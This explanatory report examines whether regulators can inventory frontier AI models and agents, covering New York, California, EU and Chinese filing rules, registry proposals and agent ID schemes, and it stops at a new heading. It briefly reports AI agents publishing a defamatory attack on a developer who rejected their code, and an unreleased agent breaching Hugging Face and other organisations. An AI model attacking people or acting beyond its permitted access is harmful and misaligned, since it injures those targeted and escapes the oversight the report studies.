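# Whether regulators can keep an accurate inventory of deployed frontier AI systems and agents

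## What an inventory of AI systems would have to record

An inventory, or register, of AI systems is a list of those systems and the people answerable for them, kept by or for a public authority. Governments keep comparable lists of medicines, chemicals, nuclear material and companies, but have only begun to do so for AI. Some now require filings from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10^26. Other governments are designing IDs for agents. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying a ticket or running code, with little human input at each step. An agent ID would link the software to whoever is responsible for it. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes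 one such ID, an "agent code" that Estonia's government has drafted.

### What a regulator would use it for

After an accident, the regulator needs to know who can be held legally responsible. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national lists of frontier models, with company registration as the starting point. A company that registers must nominate someone to receive legal papers. This makes it possible to sue the company, because a legal action begins with the delivery of those papers.

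In two incidents in 2026, the party responsible for an AI agent was at first unknown. In February an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the widely used plotting library Matplotlib, because Shambaugh had rejected its code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward later that month, but anonymously, so a court still would not have known whom to summon. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agent was its own. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s accidental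 cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model was unreleased. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register models before public deployment, and a list built on that rule might have had no entry for this model.

To support a recall, an inventory has to record more than a product's name, because the order must reach every place the product went. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices holds identifiers, models and versions for this reason. If an AI developer runs its model only on its own servers, a single order to the developer can take the model off the market. Recalling an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is harder because nobody has a full list of the copies.

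Officials also need to know whom a rule binds before anything goes wrong. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable models, warns that regulators without this knowledge might aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. A duty to test a model before release falls on its developer, the organisation that trained it (EU law calls whoever puts it on the market the "provider"). A duty to supervise an agent falls more naturally on its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, regardless of who developed the model. An inventory has to name both the developer and the operator to support both duties.

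### Developers, models, services and agents

A clerk could keep a list of frontier AI developers in a spreadsheet, because there are few of them, they last for years, and the press follows them closely. McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only "a handful of leading labs" could build frontier models, and even a generous count of firms training large general-purpose models would come to a few dozen.

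Models are more numerous, and developers replace them within months. The total depends heavily on whether a register counts fine-tuned copies, which are existing models that someone has trained further. To keep thousands of low-risk models off the list, McKernon and colleagues suggested setting a high threshold for entry and letting developers group related models into families. This keeps the list short, but a copy altered by someone other than the developer may not get its own entry.

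A service is what a customer uses, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a program that screens job applicants. The European Commission says in its published answers on the EU's AI Act that a model becomes an "AI system" only with further components, such as a user interface. Thousands of services can run on one model. A service can also use several models and replace them overnight without changing its name or web page.

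Running agents are the hardest to list. The Commission's answers treat them as ordinary AI systems, not as a separate legal category, so a filing would normally describe the product and leave out the copies running at a given time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, estimates that the EU's register of high-risk systems probably does not cover most agents. The number of running agents could become enormous, and a sub-agent may exist for only seconds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task, and a prediction by Amazon's chief executive that there will be "billions" of agents.

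It is not obvious what an inventory should count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an assistant to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-weight agents. Months later the police arrive because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. "Thick" identity sorts the software itself into distinct agents with stable goals, so that the law could penalise them directly. They think thin identity is not enough, since the principal may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what the software will do.

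Thin identity is usually enough for finding a responsible party, recalling a product or applying a rule. A regulator with one of these aims doesn't need to decide whether it is dealing with one agent or eighteen, as long as every action can be traced to someone responsible.

### A chain from developer to client

A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. Alder trains a frontier model and sells access to it through Birch, a cloud company. Cedar, a reseller in another country, buys access from Birch and sells it to Dogwood, a start-up that runs thousands of agents for small shops and debt collectors. Elm, which has no dealings with the others, has downloaded and fine-tuned an open-weight model and runs it on machines in its basement.

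Alder can file a good record of itself and its model. This is self-reporting, in which a party files the record about itself. But Alder cannot supply a list of users, because Birch handles the sales.

Birch knows who pays it and could tell the regulator. This would be third-party reporting, in which someone else who sees the same facts files a report, as banks and employers do for tax. But everything Dogwood's agents do reaches Birch as traffic on Cedar's account. Unless Birch's contract obliges Cedar to name its customers, Birch can trace that traffic only to Cedar, which is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Cedar itself may know Dogwood only as an email address and a payment card.

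Only Dogwood can say which agent worked for which client. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes three ways to record this: identifiers that show an agent's involvement, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. All three need Dogwood's cooperation, and Dogwood may delete its logs or go out of business. It may also buy from several suppliers at once. The Decoder reports that the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun rotated between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A firm that used several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price, would also divide the evidence among them.

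The shop, bank or public office that an agent contacts could also keep a record, if it knew that it was dealing with software. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, that some agents sign their traffic, while others work inside the customer's own browser session and may look exactly like the customer.

With Elm, the regulator has far fewer places to look. Elm pays nobody for access, so no supplier has an account in its name. The website that hosts the model may have logged a download, and a dealer may remember selling the chips, but the regulator could not learn from either what Elm did next. Unless someone harmed by Elm's system complains, the regulator depends on Elm to report itself.

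Even if every firm in the first chain kept its records, tracing one agent would be slow. Open Ownership's *Understanding beneficial ownership data use*, a study of how investigators use company records, quotes a tax official on requesting information without direct access to a register. The official sends a letter, allows a week for the reply, sends two reminders, and then turns to enforcement, which easily takes more than three weeks in all. At that pace, a regulator that had to go through Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood in turn would need about twelve weeks, and Cedar, as a foreign firm, could ignore the letter altogether.

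### Four measures of accuracy

"Accurate" covers four separate properties, and a register can do well on one and badly on another. Coverage is the share of required entries that the register contains, and Elm lowers it by never filing. Correctness is the share of entries that were true when made, and it falls if Cedar registers as an end user when it is a reseller. Currency is the share of once-true entries that are still true, and it falls when Dogwood changes suppliers in March and tells no one. Linkage is the share of entries that lead to the person responsible. An entry giving Cedar's registered office may be true and up to date but fail on linkage because the address is only a mail-forwarding desk.

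Small failures on each measure compound. If 1,000 services belong on a register and each measure is at 90%, the register lists 900 of them. Of those entries, 810 were accurate when made, 729 are still accurate, and about 656 also lead to the right person. About 66% of the services (0.9^4) therefore have a usable entry, although an auditor who checked any one measure would have reported 90%. For 90% of services to have a usable entry, each measure would have to reach about 97.4%.

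The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. This doesn't affect the first three measures, because each is a share of what the previous one left. But linkage is a share of all 900 entries, so the result depends on how many of the 90 entries that lead nowhere are also among the 171 that are false or out of date. If all of them are, 729 usable entries remain, and if none are, 639 remain. The result is therefore between 64% and 73%.

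A more serious worry is that the missing third may not be a random sample of services. McKernon and colleagues list the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation among developers' reasons for not reporting. Arbel and colleagues expect everyone who makes or uses agents to prefer, other things equal, that the agents' actions be hard to trace. Operators who expect trouble have more reason than most to stay off the list, so a register that works for 66% of all services could work for a much smaller share of the ones a regulator ends up looking for.

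How up to date an inventory is depends on how long its facts last and how often someone checks them. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. If facts change at random at a steady rate, and each check corrects every change, the average share of entries that are true on a given day is (1 − e^(−T/L)) / (T/L), where T is the time between checks and L is the average life of the fact. If T is six months, the share is 95% for a fact that lasts five years on average, such as a developer's name and address, and 79% for one that lasts a year. If start-ups change suppliers every month, the share of supplier entries that are true is 17%. For an agent that runs for a minute, the share is practically zero, and no tolerable increase in paperwork would raise it much.

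Any record of individual agents would have to come from the software as it runs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, points out that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, but that developers can build them to write detailed logs of everything they do, which human employees do not.

### Why company ownership registers are a fair comparison

Few AI registers have run long enough for anyone to audit them, but registers of company ownership have, and they face a similar problem. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, often through shell companies, which do no real business and exist to hold assets or sign contracts. Cedar might belong to a shell company in one country, which belongs to another shell company in a second country, which belongs to a man who keeps his name off the paperwork. Many governments now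 require companies to declare their beneficial owners. Banks must also carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is before the bank serves them. Birch would be doing the same if it had to identify Cedar before selling it access.

An inventory of AI systems would closely resemble an ownership register, which relies largely on self-reporting by people who sometimes have good reason to mislead, and which has to trace ownership across borders and through intermediaries. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity with know-your-customer rules, and they liken the creation of many agents to hide a principal to setting up "subsidiaries of subsidiaries". Some proposals are modeled directly on corporate law, such as Werbach's for tiered registration of agents, which *Law at the Speed of AI* describes.

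Users of ownership registers also complain about problems that would trouble an AI regulator. Open Ownership found that they need unique identifiers that stay the same over time to tell whether two records concern the same person. In a report Open Ownership quotes, the UK's competition authority said the British register had no unique identifiers for owners, so it had to match names, birth dates and nationalities to see whether one person controlled several firms. Cedar's place in the chain is similar to that of trusts, which often fall under different rules and where, according to one investigator of land ownership, "the trail goes dead".

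The comparison with company ownership registers is imperfect. A company comes into being by registering, so the state starts with a nearly complete list of companies and only has to find out who owns them. An AI service or agent can run without anyone's permission, so regulators must first find out that it exists. Arbel and colleagues also estimate that starting a new instance of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. Frontier developers, on the other hand, are much easier to find than the average shell company, because they advertise their models and need very large amounts of computing power to train them. Evidence from ownership registers therefore applies most directly to firms like Cedar and Dogwood, which are companies themselves. It probably understates how well regulators could track Alder and overstates how well they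 could list Dogwood's agents.

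## What laws and official filing schemes record about models and their developers

Most filing duties in force or about to start fall on firms like Alder, the developer in the hypothetical chain, and few fall on the resellers and operators below it. In New York, who must file depends on both computing power and revenue. The EU has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test, but covers only models that reach the European market. China requires filings from services that its public can use. None of the three requires anyone to list running agents.

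### New York's list of developers

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

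The statement gives every name the developer does business under, the addresses of its head office and each New York office, and three people officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. Few large listed companies have a shareholder that big, so a listed developer could often leave the ownership section blank. A subsidiary of a listed company would normally have to name its parent.

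Section 1428 doesn't require the statement to name any models. The office can ask for more than the minimum, but it only has to publish a list of developers, without their contact details. The same law separately requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its own website before deploying a new or modified frontier model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. With so few developers, an official could compile a decent list of released models from these reports in an afternoon, but wouldn't learn who uses them. Cedar and Dogwood, the reseller and the start-up in the example, have nothing to file.

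Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or any reported fact changes materially. If a developer updated it only at renewals, the entry for a fact that lasts five years on average would be correct 82% of the time, by the formula in the previous section. With six-monthly checks, it would be correct 95% of the time.

The fine for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or 0.073% of $500 million, the smallest revenue at which the duty applies. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which can be a failure to file, and up to $3 million for later ones. With the first-violation penalty added, a year without filing would cost the smallest firm covered at most 0.27% of its revenue, plus its unpaid share of the office's running costs, which the law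 divides among the developers. McKernon and colleagues had preferred fines set as a share of turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a small team has little effect on a large laboratory.

The small fine probably won't matter much for the best-known firms, because their absence from a published list of a dozen names would be obvious and embarrassing. Firms near the thresholds are more likely to be missing, since a developer calculates its own training compute and a private company's revenue is not public. The revenue test also means that a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without ever having to appear on the list, though it would still have to report incidents to the state.

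### California and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million as New York's RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York borrowed much of California's language but shortened the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement. Large developers publish a safety framework on their own websites, and all frontier developers publish transparency reports on theirs. These documents contain enough information for a list of frontier models, but readers have to compile it themselves.

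President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the US federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover developers' plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues noted at the time that no existing model had reached the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the quarterly reports began.

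The current arrangement is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and said it imposed no licensing requirement. But in the same month the government blocked two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the episode as a warning to European firms that depend on a single model. The legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Federal officials presumably know a good deal about the few models they have examined, but in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

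### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since a developer usually plans a large training run in advance, the notice can be due before the run ends.

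The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider avoids the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. A developer that doesn't notify the Commission can therefore still end up on the list, provided someone notices the model.

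Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. There was no public sign of such a list by early December 2026. The Commission may be slow or may have posted the list somewhere obscure, but its behaviour in September doesn't suggest that a public inventory exists. After a series of incidents involving AI agents, journalists asked which model versions were available in the EU, and the Commission declined to answer, as Cornelißen reports from the German news site heise.

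Many general-purpose models are trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of models between the two thresholds must write technical documentation and keep it current, but they give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, only on request. Providers of open-weight models in this range can be exempt from both the documentation and the duty to appoint an EU representative if their licence is free and they publish enough about the model. As a result, the models that are easiest to copy and modify often have the least information on official record.

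Who counts as the provider can also change along the chain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when a product sold in the EU contains a model from outside the EU, the original developer is normally the provider. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the firm that built the model into the product becomes the provider instead. Suppose Alder's terms ruled out Europe and Dogwood sold its agents there anyway. Dogwood would legally become the provider of a frontier model whose internals it had never seen, and it might not know that it had to notify the Commission.

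### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a firm with revenue of $500 million, 3% is $15 million, about 41 times what New York's daily fine would total over a year.

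The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

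The requests went to more than 30 providers. Cornelißen cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that most of them were not yet in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions that the office had held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since 2025, so it already knew the most prominent developers. Writing mostly to firms it was not yet in contact with is how a regulator would look for less visible ones. The office must have had some list of its own to write to that many firms. Providers can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, so their answers should be more reliable than those to a voluntary survey.

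The office also has ways to learn about providers from others. It has opened a tool for complaints, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Birch, the cloud company in the example, could in principle report Alder, but no comparable arrangement would require it to report its own customers.

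Compliance with a related duty gives some idea of how complete official filings might be. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the data used to train it. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for these summaries when enforcement began. If the 20 missing summaries are additional to the 39, about 66% of the expected documents existed. Some of the missing summaries may not be violations, because models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and providers may disagree with AIAL about what counts as a separate model. Still, on that count about a third of the summaries were missing a year after the duty began, even though they must be public and the firms are easy to find.

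### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a database of AI systems, the finished products that run on models. Under the European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), the provider of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Providers must also register when they have concluded that a product in one of these areas is not high-risk. This is a sensible rule for an inventory because it lets officials check borderline cases as well as the systems that providers class as high-risk.

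The European Union will list some of the most sensitive systems, those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, in a restricted section of its database. That section has fewer details, and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read it.

The database will be of little use for some time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Registering a high-risk system makes little sense until those rules define what one is. The Omnibus kept the duty to register systems that their providers consider not high-risk, calling it "crucial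 for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information providers must enter.

Even when it fills up, the database will contain more information about products than about models. McKernon and colleagues describe it as primarily a contact directory. A regulator looking for every hiring tool that runs on Alder's model would find the hiring tools, but would then have to ask each provider which model its tool uses. Most of Dogwood's agents serve small shops and would not need an entry unless the shops used them for something on the high-risk list. The case might be less clear for the agents it runs for debt collectors.

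### When a fine-tuned copy becomes a new model

A model that someone downloads and trains further is new in an ordinary sense, but whether it counts as new in law depends on how much computing power the extra training took.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Someone modifying a systemic-risk model that took 10^26 operations can therefore use up to 3.3 × 10^25 without becoming the provider of a new model if they know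 the original figure, but only a tenth as much if they don't.

California sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a laboratory cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves, so someone who modifies another developer's model doesn't inherit that developer's total.

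| Operations used to train the original model | Extra training that makes a modifier a provider in the EU | Extra training that makes a modifier a frontier developer in California |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | more than 10^24 | more than 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^25 | more than 10^25 | more than 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26 | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^27 | more than 10^27 | more than 10^26 |

The EU's rule is stricter for those who modify smaller models and looser for those who modify the very largest. The two rules set the same threshold when the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. In practice, neither covers many modifications. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to pass its threshold. If Elm, the firm with machines in its basement,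 used 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model that took 3 × 10^25 to train, it would have to use 10,000 times more before the EU regarded it as a provider.

The European Commission deliberately chose a high threshold so that the great majority of firms can build on existing models without the paperwork of a developer. That is a reasonable goal, but computing power is a poor guide to how much a copy's behaviour has changed. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that it is "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities, and a small amount of further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Elm's copy could be much more dangerous than the original without anyone having to make a filing for it.

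The EU applies a different rule to developers who modify their own models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that anything the original provider does after the main training run, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, counts as part of the same model. A developer could therefore release five versions over a year and owe the Commission only one notification. New York asks for a transparency report for modified versions too, so the same five releases could produce five reports there.

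AIAL found a training-data summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. One summary may be enough if OpenAI made Sol from Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it did, so they can't settle how many models OpenAI has on the market. AIAL chose to count the two separately. An inventory of models needs a rule for such cases before anyone can say what share of models it covers.

### China's two tiers

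China has run a filing system longer than the EU or any US state, and its register covers services as well as the models behind them. McKernon and colleagues trace the system to 2021 rules that require developers of certain algorithms, mostly those able to influence public opinion, to file their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of release. The government extended the system to generative AI in 2023.

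China's filing scheme now has two levels. A company that offers the public a service based on its own model must pass a security assessment and complete a full filing, which goes through the provincial internet regulator to the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose app only calls another company's filed model needs a lighter registration with the local regulator. The administration publishes the names on both lists. It also tells companies to display the name and filing number of the model in their apps, so that a user or an inspector can trace an app to a filed model. None of the Western schemes links a service to its model in this way. In the example, Dogwood would have to register and name Alder's model.

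The lists show that service filing works better than app registration. The administration counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps at the end of 2024, and 346 and 159 by the end of March 2025. Apps that call somebody else's model should greatly outnumber the models, yet the register had fewer than one app for every two filed services. App registration was newer than filing and growing faster, but the gap is too large for its newness to explain fully.

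The regulator's own enforcement also suggests that the register is incomplete. In a campaign that began in April 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs inside larger apps, and agents. Its targets included services that had skipped filing or registration, as well as products such as those for cloning voices or undressing people in photographs. The total doesn't show how many of the 3,500 should have been on the register, but even if only one in ten should have been, 350 would have been missing when the register held 159 apps. China has strong powers over its app stores and internet companies, so this result is discouraging for governments with weaker powers.

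### Proposals for a register of models

Earlier proposals addressed several of the gaps in these laws. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) suggested that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, should confidentially tell their government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. They expected nearly everyone who registered to be well-meaning, and thought this was useful because anyone who avoided such an easy duty would deserve a closer look. This only works if the government has another way to find the firms that didn't register.

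A year later, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the idea in detail. A model would have to be registered if it passed any one of several thresholds: 10^26 training operations, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or piece of a word), or 10^12 active parameters. For models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, 10^23 operations would be enough. Using several measures makes it harder for developers to avoid registration by keeping one of them low.

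The entry would contain much more than New York requires. It would give the developer's legal name and trade names, a unique name for each version of the model, its release date, and whether it is still on the market. It would also describe the training data, the hardware, the security measures, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the developer monitors use after release. Listing major clients would be optional, so a regulator would not routinely learn who runs the model.

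The proposal would require developers to file in full only for the most capable model in a family of related models. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, training compute or training data, or did markedly better on a test of dangerous capabilities. If each new version were 19% larger than the last, the fourth would be about twice the size of the original, and none of the four would have needed a full entry on grounds of size. The proposal partly guards against this by requiring a new family after two years.

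Besides imposing fines, the proposal would require business users to check that any qualifying model they use is on the register, which is its most unusual feature. Banks must check their customers in a similar way, and pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed doctor. The state would need fewer inspectors, because a developer that failed to register would lose its customers. The proposal acknowledges that pursuing individual members of the public would waste resources, so the duty would mainly bind companies that build on models or resell them.

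For a developer like Alder, this might well work better than New York's daily fine, because Birch, with a large business to protect, would refuse to sell an unregistered model. The rule would do much less further down the supply chain. Cedar and Dogwood would have to look up Alder's model, but they wouldn't have to file anything, so the register would still not contain them. A buyer would also have to trust the seller about which model it was getting, since the register would show only that a model of that name exists. The duty applies only to models above the thresholds, so a buyer would need to know how a model was trained to tell whether it had to check. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give their large clients contractual guarantees, but buyers would then be relying on the party with the most reason to give a misleading answer.

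One of the three objections addressed in the proposal is that frequent or detailed filings could slow developers down, discourage some from filing at all, and overwhelm an office with a small budget. The proposal therefore calls for two updates a year instead of the Commerce Department's four, and mostly for information that developers already have. The expense of a few forms seems a weak objection for laboratories that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. It would be more serious for start-ups if the thresholds stayed fixed while training became cheaper.

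The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would be worth stealing, because it would hold trade secrets, the locations of data centres and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. They would therefore keep everything confidential except for a search page where anyone could check whether a particular model was registered. This protects developers, but it also removes one of the easiest ways to find mistakes, because journalists, rivals and former employees couldn't read the entries and correct them.

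The remaining objection is about scope, and the paper only partly answers it. It sets the thresholds just above the models of the time so that nobody would have to register old ones. It acknowledges that better methods will let later models do more with the same computing power, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing share of capable models. It recommends that regulators keep adjusting the thresholds and eventually replace them with direct tests of what a model can do, which it did not consider good enough in 2024.

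### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model behind the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, for example, was unreleased.

New York has the broadest rule. A company that develops a frontier model in the state must file a disclosure statement, even if no one outside the company ever uses the model. But the statement need not name the model, so an official reading it would learn that the company exists but nothing about what it is running. Large developers must also send the office a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These confidential summaries are the closest thing in any of the schemes to a regular official record of unreleased models. They describe risks and are not lists of models, so how much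 they reveal about particular models will depend on how the office words its forms. California has a similar requirement.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer service would probably qualify, while one the company is only testing probably would not.

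The European Commission tells providers that they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This duty seems to apply well before release, so a developer that intends to sell the model in Europe would have to file during training. It is much less clear what a developer must file for a model it does not plan to release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the investigation had raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

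China's rules for generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public, so an internal model needs no filing. McKernon and colleagues would also require registration only at public release. They accept that a model could do harm earlier if it escaped during tests or its parameters were stolen, and they note that drug companies must register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacturing. They still chose the later date because a developer can't accurately describe an unfinished model and many experimental models never become products. Those reasons were fair in 2024 but are weaker after the Hugging Face breach. A short early notice, with the details to follow at release, would avoid most of the difficulty.

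## How proposed agent identity schemes would work

Plans for giving agents IDs come mostly from researchers and engineers, with a few governments following. The plans differ on who should keep the record and whether a business that meets an agent has to ask for its ID.

### An ID for every conversation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat with it. The proposal draws partly on aircraft tail numbers, which identify individual planes and let officials look up their repairs and accidents. Each ID would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. It would link to the developer's published description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that this one created.

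Chan and colleagues illustrate how agent IDs would work with an example of telephone fraud. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent spreads the work over sub-agents run by several AI companies. Each company issues an ID to the sub-agent it runs, with a link to the agent that started it. The sub-agent presents the ID when it asks for a phone line, and the phone company stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies that issued them, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save them time.

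Before relying on an ID, the phone company has to know it is genuine. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one in another company's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing tools can handle all three: ordinary web encryption, digital signatures, and methods that bind a signed label to a particular output. A genuine ID can still contain wrong information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the description it published at launch.

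The company that runs the system would issue the IDs and keep the records. With no central list, a regulator would have no records until it requested them. In the earlier example, Birch, the cloud company, could attach an ID to every session on the account of Cedar, the reseller. But Cedar and Dogwood, the start-up that runs the agents, would then have to pass the ID on, and Chan and colleagues leave such chains to later work. Elm, which runs an open-weight model in its basement, has no company to issue its IDs. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically gives websites free security certificates.

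One person can collect any number of IDs, because every new chat is supposed to get one. The IDs are linked as a safeguard, but a user can break the links by pasting the text of an old chat into a new one. Chan and colleagues recommended that services continue to admit agents with no ID, perhaps while limiting how fast those agents can make financial transactions.

### Hiding the principal from the shop

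In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies met to design a more complete scheme, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe. The agent registers with an independent registry, which records its principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". "Pairwise" means that each business the agent deals with sees a different identifier, so two businesses can't match their records. The identifier works like a car's licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner.

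Businesses would decide how much to check. A shop selling socks could ignore identity or just confirm that the agent's identifier exists. A bank could ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as the models it uses, who provides it, whom it acts for, and what it has permission to do. If the agent caused harm, the injured party would ask the registry to trace whoever the agent was acting for. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process.

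Because the registry is separate from the AI companies, an agent could keep its registration when its operator changes providers. This would help with operators like the one behind MJ Rathbun, who rotated between providers, but only if they registered. The workshop's plan would start with voluntary adoption by industry, without new legislation or a new public body. An agent without an ID could still buy everyday goods such as socks, but Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

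The plan does not cap the number of agents one principal can register. Only the registry's operator could see that fifty agents who appear to be separate customers belong to the same person.

### Registering a company for the agent to run

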